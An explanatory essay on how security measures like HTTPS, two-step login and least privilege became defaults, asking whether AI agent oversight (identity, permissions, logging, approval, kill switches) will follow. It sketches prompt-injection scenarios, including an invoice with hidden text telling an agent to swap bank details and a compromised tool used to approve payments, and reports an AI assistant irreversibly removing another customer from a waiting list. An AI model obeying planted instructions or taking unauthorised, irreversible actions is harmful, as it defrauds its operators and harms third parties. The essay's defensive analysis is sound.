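# How infrastructure security norms became defaults and whether agent oversight will follow

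## What makes a security measure a default, and what does overseeing an AI agent involve?

A security norm is a protection that organisations expect to find in one another's computer systems, such as encrypted web traffic or a second check at login. Web encryption, tight limits on account permissions, access checks on every request and isolation between programs all began as options that most organisations did not use. AI agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input at each step, now raise a similar problem. Governments and researchers have described many ways to oversee agents, but it is unclear whether these measures will become standard before a disaster forces organisations to adopt them. The history of the older norms is the best available evidence on that question.

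### Five stages of adoption

A measure is *available* when a product offers it but users must find it and turn it on. It is *recommended* when vendors, standards bodies or governments urge people to use it. It is *on by default* when it is active unless someone turns it off. A *gatekeeper enforces* it when a party that others cannot easily bypass, such as a dominant browser or cloud provider, refuses anyone who does not use it. *A law or contract can also require* it. The last two are both mandates, meaning requirements backed by a penalty or a refusal.

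Two-step login has passed through most of these. It requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. Fortune (2021) reported that Google had encouraged users to adopt it for several years before enrolling them automatically. Google later said in *Making you safer with 2SV* that it had switched the setting on for more than 150 million people and that account compromises had fallen by 50% as a result. It also required more than 2 million YouTube creators to use two-step login to access their channels.

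Other gatekeepers followed. *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) announced that GitHub would phase in a requirement for developers on its code-hosting site to sign in with more than a password. Amazon, Microsoft and Google began or announced similar mandates for their cloud customers during 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By March 2025 Microsoft was enforcing the rule on sign-ins to the Azure administration portal for every customer organisation, and that October it began extending it to command-line and programming tools. A bank would be at the fifth stage if its regulator could fine it for accepting a password alone.

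A measure can be at different stages for different users. Microsoft's mandate exempts "workload identities", the accounts that programs use to sign in, so an AI agent using such an account doesn't have to complete a second sign-in step. A default also doesn't reach everyone. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud mandates MFA by end of 2025*, roughly 70% of frequent Google users had a second factor registered when Google Cloud announced its mandate in November 2024, so years of encouragement and automatic enrolment had not reached the rest.

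### The older norms in brief

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts a network connection and lets one side check the identity of the other. HTTPS is web traffic carried over TLS. The identity check relies on certificate authorities, organisations that browsers trust to confirm who controls a web address.

Identity and access management (IAM) is the system that controls what each person or program may do. In a cloud account, it holds the rules that let one user read a file and another delete a database.

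Least privilege is the principle of writing those rules so that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. For example, a payroll program may need to read salary records, but it does not need to erase them.

Zero trust is a design in which the system checks every request and gives no extra trust to those from inside the network. It replaces designs that let anyone who got past the outer firewall reach much of what was behind it.

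A container is a packaged program that runs isolated from other programs but shares the host computer's operating system kernel, the core that controls the hardware. Containers are one way to build a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach.

### Why useful protections go unused

Microsoft's research suggests that a second login step can block more than 99.2% of attacks that take over accounts. Yet the step had to be made mandatory, which technical factors alone don't easily explain. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to technical flaws. The paper is often credited with starting the field of security economics, as he recalled in *Security Economics*.

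Part of the trouble is that buyers cannot tell how secure a product is. Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are on offer. Secure software is like the good cars, because a vendor who spends money on protection cannot easily prove it and so cannot charge for it. Anderson was sceptical that certification would solve this, because under the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one.

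A second difficulty is that the harm from poor security often falls on someone other than those responsible for preventing it. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would happily pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect themselves would hardly pay $1 to stop their machines being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson later wrote in *The Threat* that things break when Alice guards a system and Bob pays for its failure.

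Security measures also impose burdens before they bring any benefit. In software markets the early leader tends to win, because each new user or application makes a platform more valuable to its other users. Anderson therefore thought it rational to "ship it on Tuesday" and fix the product two versions later. Mandatory security makes work harder for the outside developers a new platform needs to attract. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

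The cash-machine comparison is the best evidence because it compares different liability rules in practice, whereas the car market is a model with invented numbers. Still, other differences between the countries' banks may explain some of the gap. Two-step login shows that people can neglect security even when the harm doesn't fall mainly on others. People whose email accounts are stolen bear much of the damage themselves, and many still left the setting off. They seem to give more weight to a small nuisance today than to a large but uncertain loss later, which is why changing the default can work even where nobody's liability changes.

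All these conditions apply to AI agents. A buyer can watch an agent do its job in a demonstration but cannot easily tell how it will behave under attack. The person harmed may have had no part in the purchase. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described a case in August in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works unattended.

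### What an AI agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, identifies some common features: an agent plans and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, likewise stresses that agents make decisions autonomously, with limited human supervision.

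Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model receives an instruction, picks a tool (such as a database query or an email program), reads the result and chooses the next step. It repeats this process until it judges the task complete. Material it reads along the way can change what it does. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page, hoping the model will follow them.

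Suppose a company has an agent handle supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares each with the purchase order, enters it in the accounting system and arranges payment. One invoice contains a line of hidden text with instructions for the agent to replace the supplier's bank details with a thief's.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers and approves payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The agencies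 advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with letting an agent release money.

### Six parts of oversight

Agent oversight consists of measures that let people identify an agent, limit its permissions, isolate it, log its activity, approve its actions or monitor them automatically, and stop it.

*Identity.* If the invoice agent signs in with an accounts clerk's password, the accounting system cannot distinguish its actions from hers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys. IMDA adds that the identity may need to be linked to a responsible person or department. Much of the design is still unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should expire with each task, and how to tie it to the human who authorised the work. Galluzzo (2026)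 reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

*Permission limits.* The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox and the purchase orders, and to create payment entries. It does not need to edit bank details, and if it has no permission to do so, the hidden text has no effect. The software that carries out the agent's requests has to enforce this limit, because a model that only has a written instruction never to change bank details might still follow the hidden text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found such deterministic enforcement prominent in research but nearly absent from the five commercial agents it examined.

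Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary programs. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at the outset. Permissions are also less precise than intentions. An agent permitted to pay a supplier, for example, can pay the same invoice twice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, urges tools to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it is meant to do.

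The company can isolate the agent in a container that reaches only the mail server and the accounting system, so malicious code in an attachment has nowhere else to spread. Isolation does little to stop the fraudulent payment, however, because the payment would go through a connection the agent is supposed to have.

A useful activity log records which invoice the agent read, which tools it called, under whose authority, and with what result. Under the five-country guidance, agents could not write to the logs, and any request to delete them would be held until a human had reviewed it. Volume is a practical obstacle, because long chains of reasoning generate large, repetitive records. But without a good record, a supplier who disputes a missing payment has little evidence.

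Overseeing an AI agent can involve human approval, automated monitoring, or both. An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. If an agent handles 300 invoices a day with six actions each, approving every action would mean 1,800 prompts, or five hours of work at ten seconds each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible for longer tasks and calls for human decisions at set points, supplemented by monitoring and AI-assisted review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes three tiers: low-risk reads go ahead and are logged, medium-risk operations must pass a check by the server, and payments or deletions need fresh approval from the owner.

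For the invoice agent, a person might approve new suppliers and payment runs, while software flags a bill far above a supplier's usual amount. The quality of the approval prompts also matters, because a bare request to allow an action doesn't show how much authority the person is giving the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that practitioners who keep clicking "yes" may simply be tired. Researchers are still studying how many prompts are too many.

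*The means to stop.* July guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent, along with live monitoring and alerts. The company could revoke the invoice agent's credentials, which is simple if the agent has its own and awkward if it shares the clerk's. Stopping the agent would not recover money that has already left the bank. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the general point that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail where actions are irreversible. Delaying each payment by a few hours would give the company time to stop it.

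### What it would mean for oversight to follow

Each part of agent oversight will have followed the older norms if customers who install a mainstream agent product get that protection without changing any settings. A gatekeeper's rule or a legal duty also counts if it covers most agents in use, but published advice does not. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act shows why coverage matters. It requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt AI systems, but only those the Act classes as high-risk.

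| Part | What would count as following |
|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent signs in under its own identity, linked to a responsible person or team |
| Permission limits | A new agent starts with minimal access, and software outside the model blocks anything beyond it |
| Isolation | The agent runs in a sandbox with restricted files and network access unless someone removes the restriction |
| Activity logs | Recording starts with the first action, and the agent cannot alter the record |
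| Approval or automated monitoring | High-consequence actions wait for a person, and software watches the rest |
| Means to stop | An operator can halt the agent and revoke its access at once, and irreversible actions wait long enough for that to matter |

Some of these are much easier for a vendor to deliver than others. A vendor can turn on logging for every customer with one decision, but it cannot set the right permissions for each customer because it does not know which suppliers a company pays or who may change those suppliers' bank details.

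## How did encrypted web connections become the default?

Encrypted web connections took 32 years to become the default. Netscape, an early browser company, developed an encryption protocol called SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, replaced it with TLS in 1999. On 21 October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks all its users for permission before making an unencrypted connection to a public website.

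For most of that time, each site owner had to decide whether to obtain a certificate, install it and keep renewing it. At first, most who did wanted only to protect passwords and card numbers, according to *Case Study #1*, a history of web encryption by the US think tank New America. Other pages travelled over plain HTTP, which anyone who controls part of the route can read or alter. That might be the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, or an internet provider that inserts adverts into other people's pages.

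### Gmail, Firesheep and Snowden

Before 2010, Gmail encrypted a whole session only if the user turned on a setting. That year Google turned it on for everyone, after Aurora, a Chinese attack on the company, and long pressure from privacy advocates. Other email and search providers then began to test HTTPS, some as an option and some by default.

Firesheep, a browser add-on that appeared the same year, showed why encrypting only the login page was not enough. After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user in every later request. If those requests go over HTTP, anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network can copy the cookie and use the account without the password. Security engineers already understood the attack, but Firesheep made it easy enough for anyone to try. US Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated it at his local coffee shop.

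In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency intercepted the traffic of major internet companies and tapped private links between their data centres. The companies worried about their security and losing customers abroad. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura, 2016) describes an "encryption rush" across the industry. In 2014 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and blocks attacks for many site owners, turned on HTTPS for every site it served.

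It is hard to say how much of the later growth Snowden's disclosures caused. New America gives them a great deal of credit, but its evidence is only that the growth came afterward. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) publishes browser records that begin in July 2014, a year after the first disclosures, so they can't show whether the trend changed. An earlier survey cited in the paper found that the number of top-million sites with certificates rose 23% between 2012 and 2013, so adoption was probably already growing. The disclosures plainly influenced some large companies, but they didn't make certificates cheaper for small businesses.

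### Rules, rewards and labels

The US government acted on its own websites first. In 2015, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum requiring HTTPS on federal sites, but it placed no duty on private companies.

Google gave many site owners a reason to adopt HTTPS when it began to favour sites that used it in search rankings. Google called this "a very lightweight signal", but even a slight advantage could matter to a shop that depends on search traffic.

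Browser makers also reserved some new features for HTTPS pages, such as the service worker, a script that can keep parts of a website working when the user is offline. Felt and colleagues think demand for such features helped persuade the most popular sites to adopt HTTPS.

In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began warning users before they entered passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) noted in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* that by April 2018 both browsers were marking HTTP sites as "not secure" more generally. An unencrypted page mostly endangers its visitors, but the warnings and the ranking rule harmed its owner too, through lost trust and traffic.

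All of these measures still left the owner with the work of getting a certificate.

### How Let's Encrypt automated certificates

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged between $69 and $399, and $178 on average, for a one-year certificate covering a single domain, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Administrators also had to generate a cryptographic key, prove that they controlled the domain, wait for the authority and edit the server's settings. Installation alone often took more than an hour. One company, StartCom, gave free certificates to non-commercial sites but charged to cancel them. This fee became a serious problem in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their certificates.

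Some older technical objections had faded by then. Faster processors and better software had made the overhead of encryption negligible for most sites. Windows XP's built-in browser could not handle several certificates at one internet address, which was awkward for companies hosting many small sites on one server, but Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014.

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 as a free certificate authority. Staff from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan had combined two projects to create it, and the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group runs it. Let's Encrypt uses ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), a protocol that lets a web server get a certificate from a certificate authority without human help. For example, the owner of a bakery with a website at bakery.example could install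 an ACME client, a program that manages certificates.

1. The client creates a pair of account keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt.
2. It orders a certificate for bakery.example.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a choice of tests that would prove control of the name.
4. In the most common test, the client places a file containing the token at a fixed address on the bakery's site and reports that it is ready.
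5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. Someone who did not control the site could not normally have put it there.
6. The client sends a signing request containing the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt issues a certificate that ties this key to bakery.example.

When the certificate is about to expire, the client requests another. Some clients also change the web server's settings, which removes the step that administrators most often got wrong. Certbot, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, can change these settings on several common servers.

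Let's Encrypt also had to get browsers to accept its certificates. A new authority can apply to join each browser's list of trusted authorities, but an updated list may take years to reach most devices. IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed in October 2014 to vouch for Let's Encrypt, so the new certificates worked at once in nearly every browser. DANE (DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities), a rival standard from 2012, also offered free authentication, but it required both browsers and websites to change, and neither had a reason to go first.

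Automation has its own weaknesses. The tests check who controls a domain name, not whether that person is honest, so a thief who registers a misspelling of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found early signs of this. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of the tests could give false results on servers shared by several customers. Let's Encrypt disabled that test immediately and later replaced it.

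### Three million dollars and 90 days

The nonprofit spent about $3.0 million in 2018. At the average 2015 price of $178, that would have bought roughly 17,000 one-year certificates. In January 2019 Let's Encrypt had 91 million certificates in force, or about three cents of annual budget for each. The comparison somewhat overstates Let's Encrypt's advantage, because the $178 is a plain average of five list prices, so many customers paid less, and donated services kept the nonprofit's own costs down. But adjusting for these factors would not close a gap of several thousandfold. Each additional certificate costs almost nothing because people play no part in issuing it.

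Let's Encrypt made its certificates valid for 90 days, when other authorities offered a year or more. A shorter lifetime limits the damage if someone steals a site's key. Aas and colleagues also wanted to push site owners to automate renewal, and they expected few people to renew by hand every quarter. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, has since decided to cut the maximum lifetime of all publicly trusted certificates to 47 days in stages.

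The arithmetic for a company that hosts 1,000 sites, each with its own certificate, looks like this if every renewal takes one hour:

| Certificate lifetime | Renewals per site each year | Staff hours each year | Chance that a given site lapses at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 90 days | about 4 | 4,000 | 59% |
| 47 days | about 8 | 8,000 | 83% |

The last column is based on a finding that, before Let's Encrypt, owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse. If the risk is the same at each renewal, the chance of getting through a year of 90-day certificates without a lapse is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. With practice, people would be quicker and more careful than these figures suggest. But 8,000 hours is the work of more than four full-time employees, and visitors to a site with a lapsed certificate see a full-page warning. A program can renew certificates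 in the background. In January 2019, 2.2% of top-million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites, even though Let's Encrypt's certificates had much shorter lifetimes.

### How researchers measured adoption

The share of the web that uses HTTPS depends on whether page loads or sites are counted. A few large sites receive a large share of visits, so most page loads can be encrypted even when most sites are not. Felt and colleagues therefore kept three kinds of evidence separate: anonymous usage statistics from Chrome and Firefox, scans of lists of websites, and traffic on one Japanese network link.

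| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Pages loaded in Chrome on Windows, February 2017 | 63% over HTTPS in the United States, 36% in Japan |
| Popular non-Google sites that send visitors to HTTPS by default (100 sites) | 24% in February 2016, 44% in February 2017 |
| Sites on a list of about a million that do so | 5% in April 2016, 10% in February 2017 |
| Share of web traffic on the Japanese link | About 20% in January 2014, about 40% in January 2017 |

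The same paper's discussion gives 17% for the million sites, but 10% matches the paper's table of results and its statement that the share had doubled.

Even the encrypted share of page loads depends on how people browse. Suppose two people each run one encrypted search and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so one in ten page loads is encrypted. The other uses the back button between results, which reloads the search page each time, so about half of the page loads are encrypted.

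All the measures rose, which is good evidence that adoption was growing. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that had begun to support HTTPS. This is an informed judgement, as the study was not designed to test why adoption grew.

Aas and colleagues report that by January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued more of the certificates then in force than all other authorities combined. Yet it accounted for only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by people using the test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere. They also report that, among 94,000 consistently popular sites that had come to use Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously held a certificate from another authority. So free certificates cannot explain much of the rise in encrypted page loads, which came mainly from decisions at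 large companies. Free certificates mattered far more to the many small sites that had never had HTTPS.

### Most small sites relied on their hosting company

Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, studied who used Let's Encrypt in its first year. He extracted the distinct domains from every certificate it had issued, using public logs, and matched them to the organisations that hosted them. By the summer of 2016, Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for about 2% of all known domains. Hosting companies accounted for 68% of those domains, and three companies alone accounted for 47%. These firms obtained certificates in bulk for customers who would probably never have done so themselves.

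Aertsen counted certificates issued, but some of them went unused. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* connected to domains that held Let's Encrypt certificates and found that only 54% were using them. Many domain owners still had to take a separate step to serve pages with a certificate after getting one.

Mirian and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites on 31 August 2017 to find which characteristics went with HTTPS. They found that 60% of the top 10,000 supported it, compared with 45% of the rest. A site's age was a weak predictor of support, and so was its server software, even where Let's Encrypt offered a tool for that software. The hosting company was a much stronger predictor. Among the less popular sites, 81% of those on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, compared with 24% on GoDaddy and 25% of sites that ran their own servers.

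The researchers opened accounts with eight of the hosting companies to see how they offered HTTPS to customers. Cloudflare turned it on automatically at no charge. GoDaddy left it out of the cheapest version of its website builder and charged extra for it on other plans. Price also appeared to matter in its own right. Among sites that changed certificate authority, 29% of the less popular ones switched to Let's Encrypt, which is free, compared with 8% of the top sites.

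This is a correlation, and owners who care about security may choose hosts that offer it. Automatic HTTPS did not guarantee high adoption either. The French company OVH turned it on for new sites, yet only 49% of its less popular sites supported HTTPS, perhaps because older ones had not changed. Still, the owner of a small blog is unlikely to choose a host for its certificates, and Aertsen's data show hosts acting on many sites at once. The two studies are good evidence that many small sites became secure because their hosts changed a setting.

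A host could do this because a certificate, like an AI agent's activity log, requires almost no knowledge of the customer's business.

### Notices and deadlines

Browser makers could also have tried writing to site owners. Zeng, Li and colleagues tested this approach in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*. The sites they chose already had HTTPS but had set it up badly, for example with an outdated version of TLS. They randomly assigned groups of 1,000 sites to receive either an email explaining the fault and how to fix it or nothing, and then scanned the sites for 56 days. Some emails came from Google's service for site owners and others from a university address.

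The emails had a moderate effect. For the faults where the researchers could detect a difference, notified sites were roughly 1.25 to 1.56 times as likely to fix them. But few sites fixed the faults without a notice, so the absolute gain was less than ten percentage points. Depending on the fault, between 7% and 34% of notified sites had fixed it by the end. Changing the subject line, the emphasis or the language made no detectable difference.

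The same team then studied a case with a deadline. In 2017 Google and Mozilla lost confidence in certificates from Symantec, a large certificate authority, because of failures in how it issued them. Both announced that their browsers would show full-screen warnings on affected sites from April 2018. The researchers emailed the owners of 665 such sites and did not email another 50. They found no significant difference between the two groups, because nearly all the owners acted. About 90% of the sites had replaced their certificates within 40 days.

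The second experiment had only 50 sites in its control group, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also had no group without a deadline, and replacing a certificate may be easier than upgrading old server software. The contrast is therefore suggestive, though these factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Neither experiment tested whether an email would persuade an owner to adopt HTTPS for the first time.

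### Why Chrome began to ask first

Depending on the operating system, 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, and 95% to 99% did around 2020. Growth then largely stopped, according to Google's own figures in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic went to private addresses, such as the page for setting up a home router. Many routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

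The last few per cent of unencrypted connections still worried Google, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit to send a user to a malicious page. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the "Not secure" label could not prevent this. People often miss it. It never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS one, although an attacker can interfere during the redirect. And it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

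A warning that appears before the page loads and requires a response deals with all three problems, but it interrupts people. Thompson and colleagues mention a rate of one unencrypted visit in 50. At that rate, someone who opened 100 pages a day would see 14 warnings a week if Chrome showed one every time, and would probably soon click through them without reading.

Google reduced the number of permission prompts for HTTP sites in several ways. Chrome exempts private addresses, where an attacker would have to be on the same local network. It asks about a public site on the first visit, then asks again only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Google also asked the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits to switch to HTTPS, which many had never considered.

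Google introduced the setting slowly. It first offered the setting as an option in 2022, then tested it as the default for a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Google planned to extend the setting in April 2026 to more than a billion people who had opted into Chrome's stronger protection, and the setting reached everyone else that autumn. Early figures from the full release show that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more.

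These numbers come from Google and measure how much the warning disrupts users, not how many people turn back when they see it or whether attacks have become rarer. They do show that a prompt can be rare enough to be worth reading once the safe option covers almost every case. The same condition would apply to approval prompts for AI agents.

### The P-256 deadline

Chrome's newest rule concerns the private keys that certificate authorities use to sign certificates. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Google said that from 15 March 2027 it intends to stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256, a widely used type of elliptic-curve cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an authority's private key from its public one, and anyone with that private key could issue a convincing certificate for any website.

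Sites whose certificates depend on a P-256 authority will need new certificates from an authority that uses a different kind of key. Otherwise Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning, the same penalty browser makers threatened in the Symantec case. Google says it has contacted every affected authority. Authorities and site owners have 102 days from the announcement to the deadline.

Symantec had already made mistakes when the browsers acted against it. This time Google cites "emerging attacks" and greater urgency about quantum-resistant encryption, but it reports no harm to users. Google can set the date alone because a website that Chrome blocks loses much of its audience, and no authority can sell certificates that produce a warning. Google also strongly encourages website owners to replace the P-256 keys they use on their own servers, but it has set no deadline for that.

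## Why is least privilege the accepted rule but still not the normal state of cloud accounts?

Least privilege is about three decades older than the cloud. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone misuses a privilege.

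Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a user complains and the administrator soon fixes it. If the system instead allows everything not forbidden, a forgotten rule causes no complaint, and the gap can stay open for years.

Cloud permission systems generally deny a request unless some rule allows it, but their customers often fall short of least privilege. This is partly because a program stops working when its permissions are too narrow, which leads someone to widen them. Permissions that are too broad don't cause a failure, so nobody has a reason to look at them again, and they tend to grow.

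### What a cloud permission looks like

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) control access by writing Identity and Access Management (IAM) policies. Each policy statement has an effect (allow or deny), a list of actions, a list of the resources they apply to, and optional conditions, such as the network a request must come from. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, and a single "deny" overrides any number of "allows".

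Suppose a payroll program has to read this year's salary files from S3, Amazon's storage service, where customers keep files in large folders called buckets. Either of these policies would let it do its job:

| Part of the policy | Wildcard version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Allow | Allow |
| Action | `s3:*` (anything S3 can do) | `s3:GetObject` (read a file) |
| Resource | `*` (every bucket in the account) | `payroll-records/2026/*` (one folder) |
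| Condition | None | Only from the company's own network |

An attacker who took over the program under the wildcard policy could read, replace or delete every file the company keeps in S3. Under the narrow policy, the attacker could still read this year's salaries, but nothing else.

The wildcard policy takes a minute to write and will never cause an error. To write the narrow one, someone has to know which folder holds the salary files, that the program never changes them, and where the program runs. The narrow policy will also fail on 1 January 2027, when the program looks for a folder called 2027. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) attributes many loose policies to teams that get repeated "access denied" errors and find it more convenient to allow more than they need.

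Even a careful administrator can misjudge a policy. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper (2025) gives the example of AWSMarketplaceFullAccess, a ready-made policy that appears to be about buying software. Someone who holds it can take over the whole account by launching a server and giving it a privileged role. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that people would make errors if they had to translate their aims into a very different language, and an IAM policy requires such a translation.

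### Amazon's storage buckets

New S3 buckets have always been private, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*. Customers opened them, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by mistake. Some wrote a policy that applied to everyone. Others used an older kind of access list to share a bucket with "authenticated users", which meant anyone with an AWS account, not just the company's own staff.

In 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that keeps a storage bucket private even when its permissions mistakenly make it public, so no one has to find the mistake first. In April 2023 the setting became the default for all new buckets, but Amazon did not change existing ones. Amazon's web console already turned it on for buckets that people created there, so the change mainly affected buckets created by software. Owners can still make a bucket public, but they must first remove the block.

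The best figures on what followed come from Datadog, which studies the accounts of its own customers, more than 600 organisations in 2022 and thousands since. Few others have so much data, but Datadog sells cloud monitoring and security tools, including remedies for the problems it counts. Companies that pay for monitoring may be more careful than others, in which case the problems are more common than Datadog's figures show. Datadog acknowledged in 2022 that its sample was biased, but considered its customers varied enough to represent AWS users in general.

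Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the block on public access covered 79% of S3 buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. Yet the share of buckets that were public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Many of those may be public on purpose, such as those holding website images, and others may predate the new default. Microsoft made a similar change for new storage accounts in November 2023, and the public share of Azure's storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. By 2025, Tafani-Dereeper reports, adoption of the blocks was levelling off. That would be expected when a default applies only to new storage and few owners change their existing storage.

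### How the Capital One theft worked

In 2019 an attacker copied the personal information of about 100 million people who had applied for credit cards from Capital One, an American bank that rented servers from Amazon. The theft had five steps, pieced together here from an indictment, *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021), and from Krebs on Security (2019), a security news site that interviewed almost a dozen experts.

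1. *Forged request.* Capital One used a web application firewall, a program that filters hostile traffic. Because the bank had misconfigured it, an outsider could trick the firewall into sending requests of the outsider's choosing. Engineers call this server-side request forgery.
2. *Metadata service.* The attacker had the firewall send a request to the metadata service, which gives each Amazon server information about itself. Only software on the server can reach this service, but the firewall qualified.
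3. *Temporary credentials.* The metadata service returned credentials for the firewall's role, the set of permissions that Capital One had given it.
4. *Over-broad role.* With those credentials, the attacker could list the files in any bucket and read them.
5. *Customer data.* The attacker copied the files to a server at home.

According to the indictment, Capital One was one of more than 30 organisations that lost data in the scheme, including a state agency and a public university.

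The metadata service was a security improvement. Customers no longer have to write passwords into their programs, and the credentials it provides soon expire. But expiry offers little protection against an attacker who can forge a request, because they can request new credentials.

Amazon told Krebs on Security that the misconfigured firewall, not its own infrastructure, had caused the breach. US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren disagreed. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law by failing to protect its servers from a well-known attack. They wrote that Google and Microsoft had built in mandatory protections years before, according to Nextgov's *Senators Push FTC to Investigate Amazon's Role in Capital One Hack* (2019). Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, had said much the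 same about Google, but conceded that copying its approach could break a lot of software already running on AWS.

Amazon released a second version of the metadata service on 19 November 2019 (AWS, *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service*, 2019), about four months after the breach became public and a month after the senators' letter. The timing suggests that the breach influenced the release, though Amazon did not present the new version as a response to it.

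Version 2 breaks the chain between the second and third steps. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must first obtain a secret token by sending a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers seldom use, and then include the token whenever it asks for credentials. Most misconfigured firewalls do not pass on PUT requests, so the attacker never gets a token. Version 2 also refuses a token to any request with a header that many proxies add to traffic they forward, and the network discards the reply containing the token if it leaves the server. Amazon found in its own analysis that these measures stop the vast majority of forged requests, but not all.

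A narrower role would have helped at the fourth step. The attacker would still have obtained credentials, but could have used them only for what the firewall needed to do. If the firewall only needed to save logs to one bucket, for example, the attacker could not have read any credit card applications.

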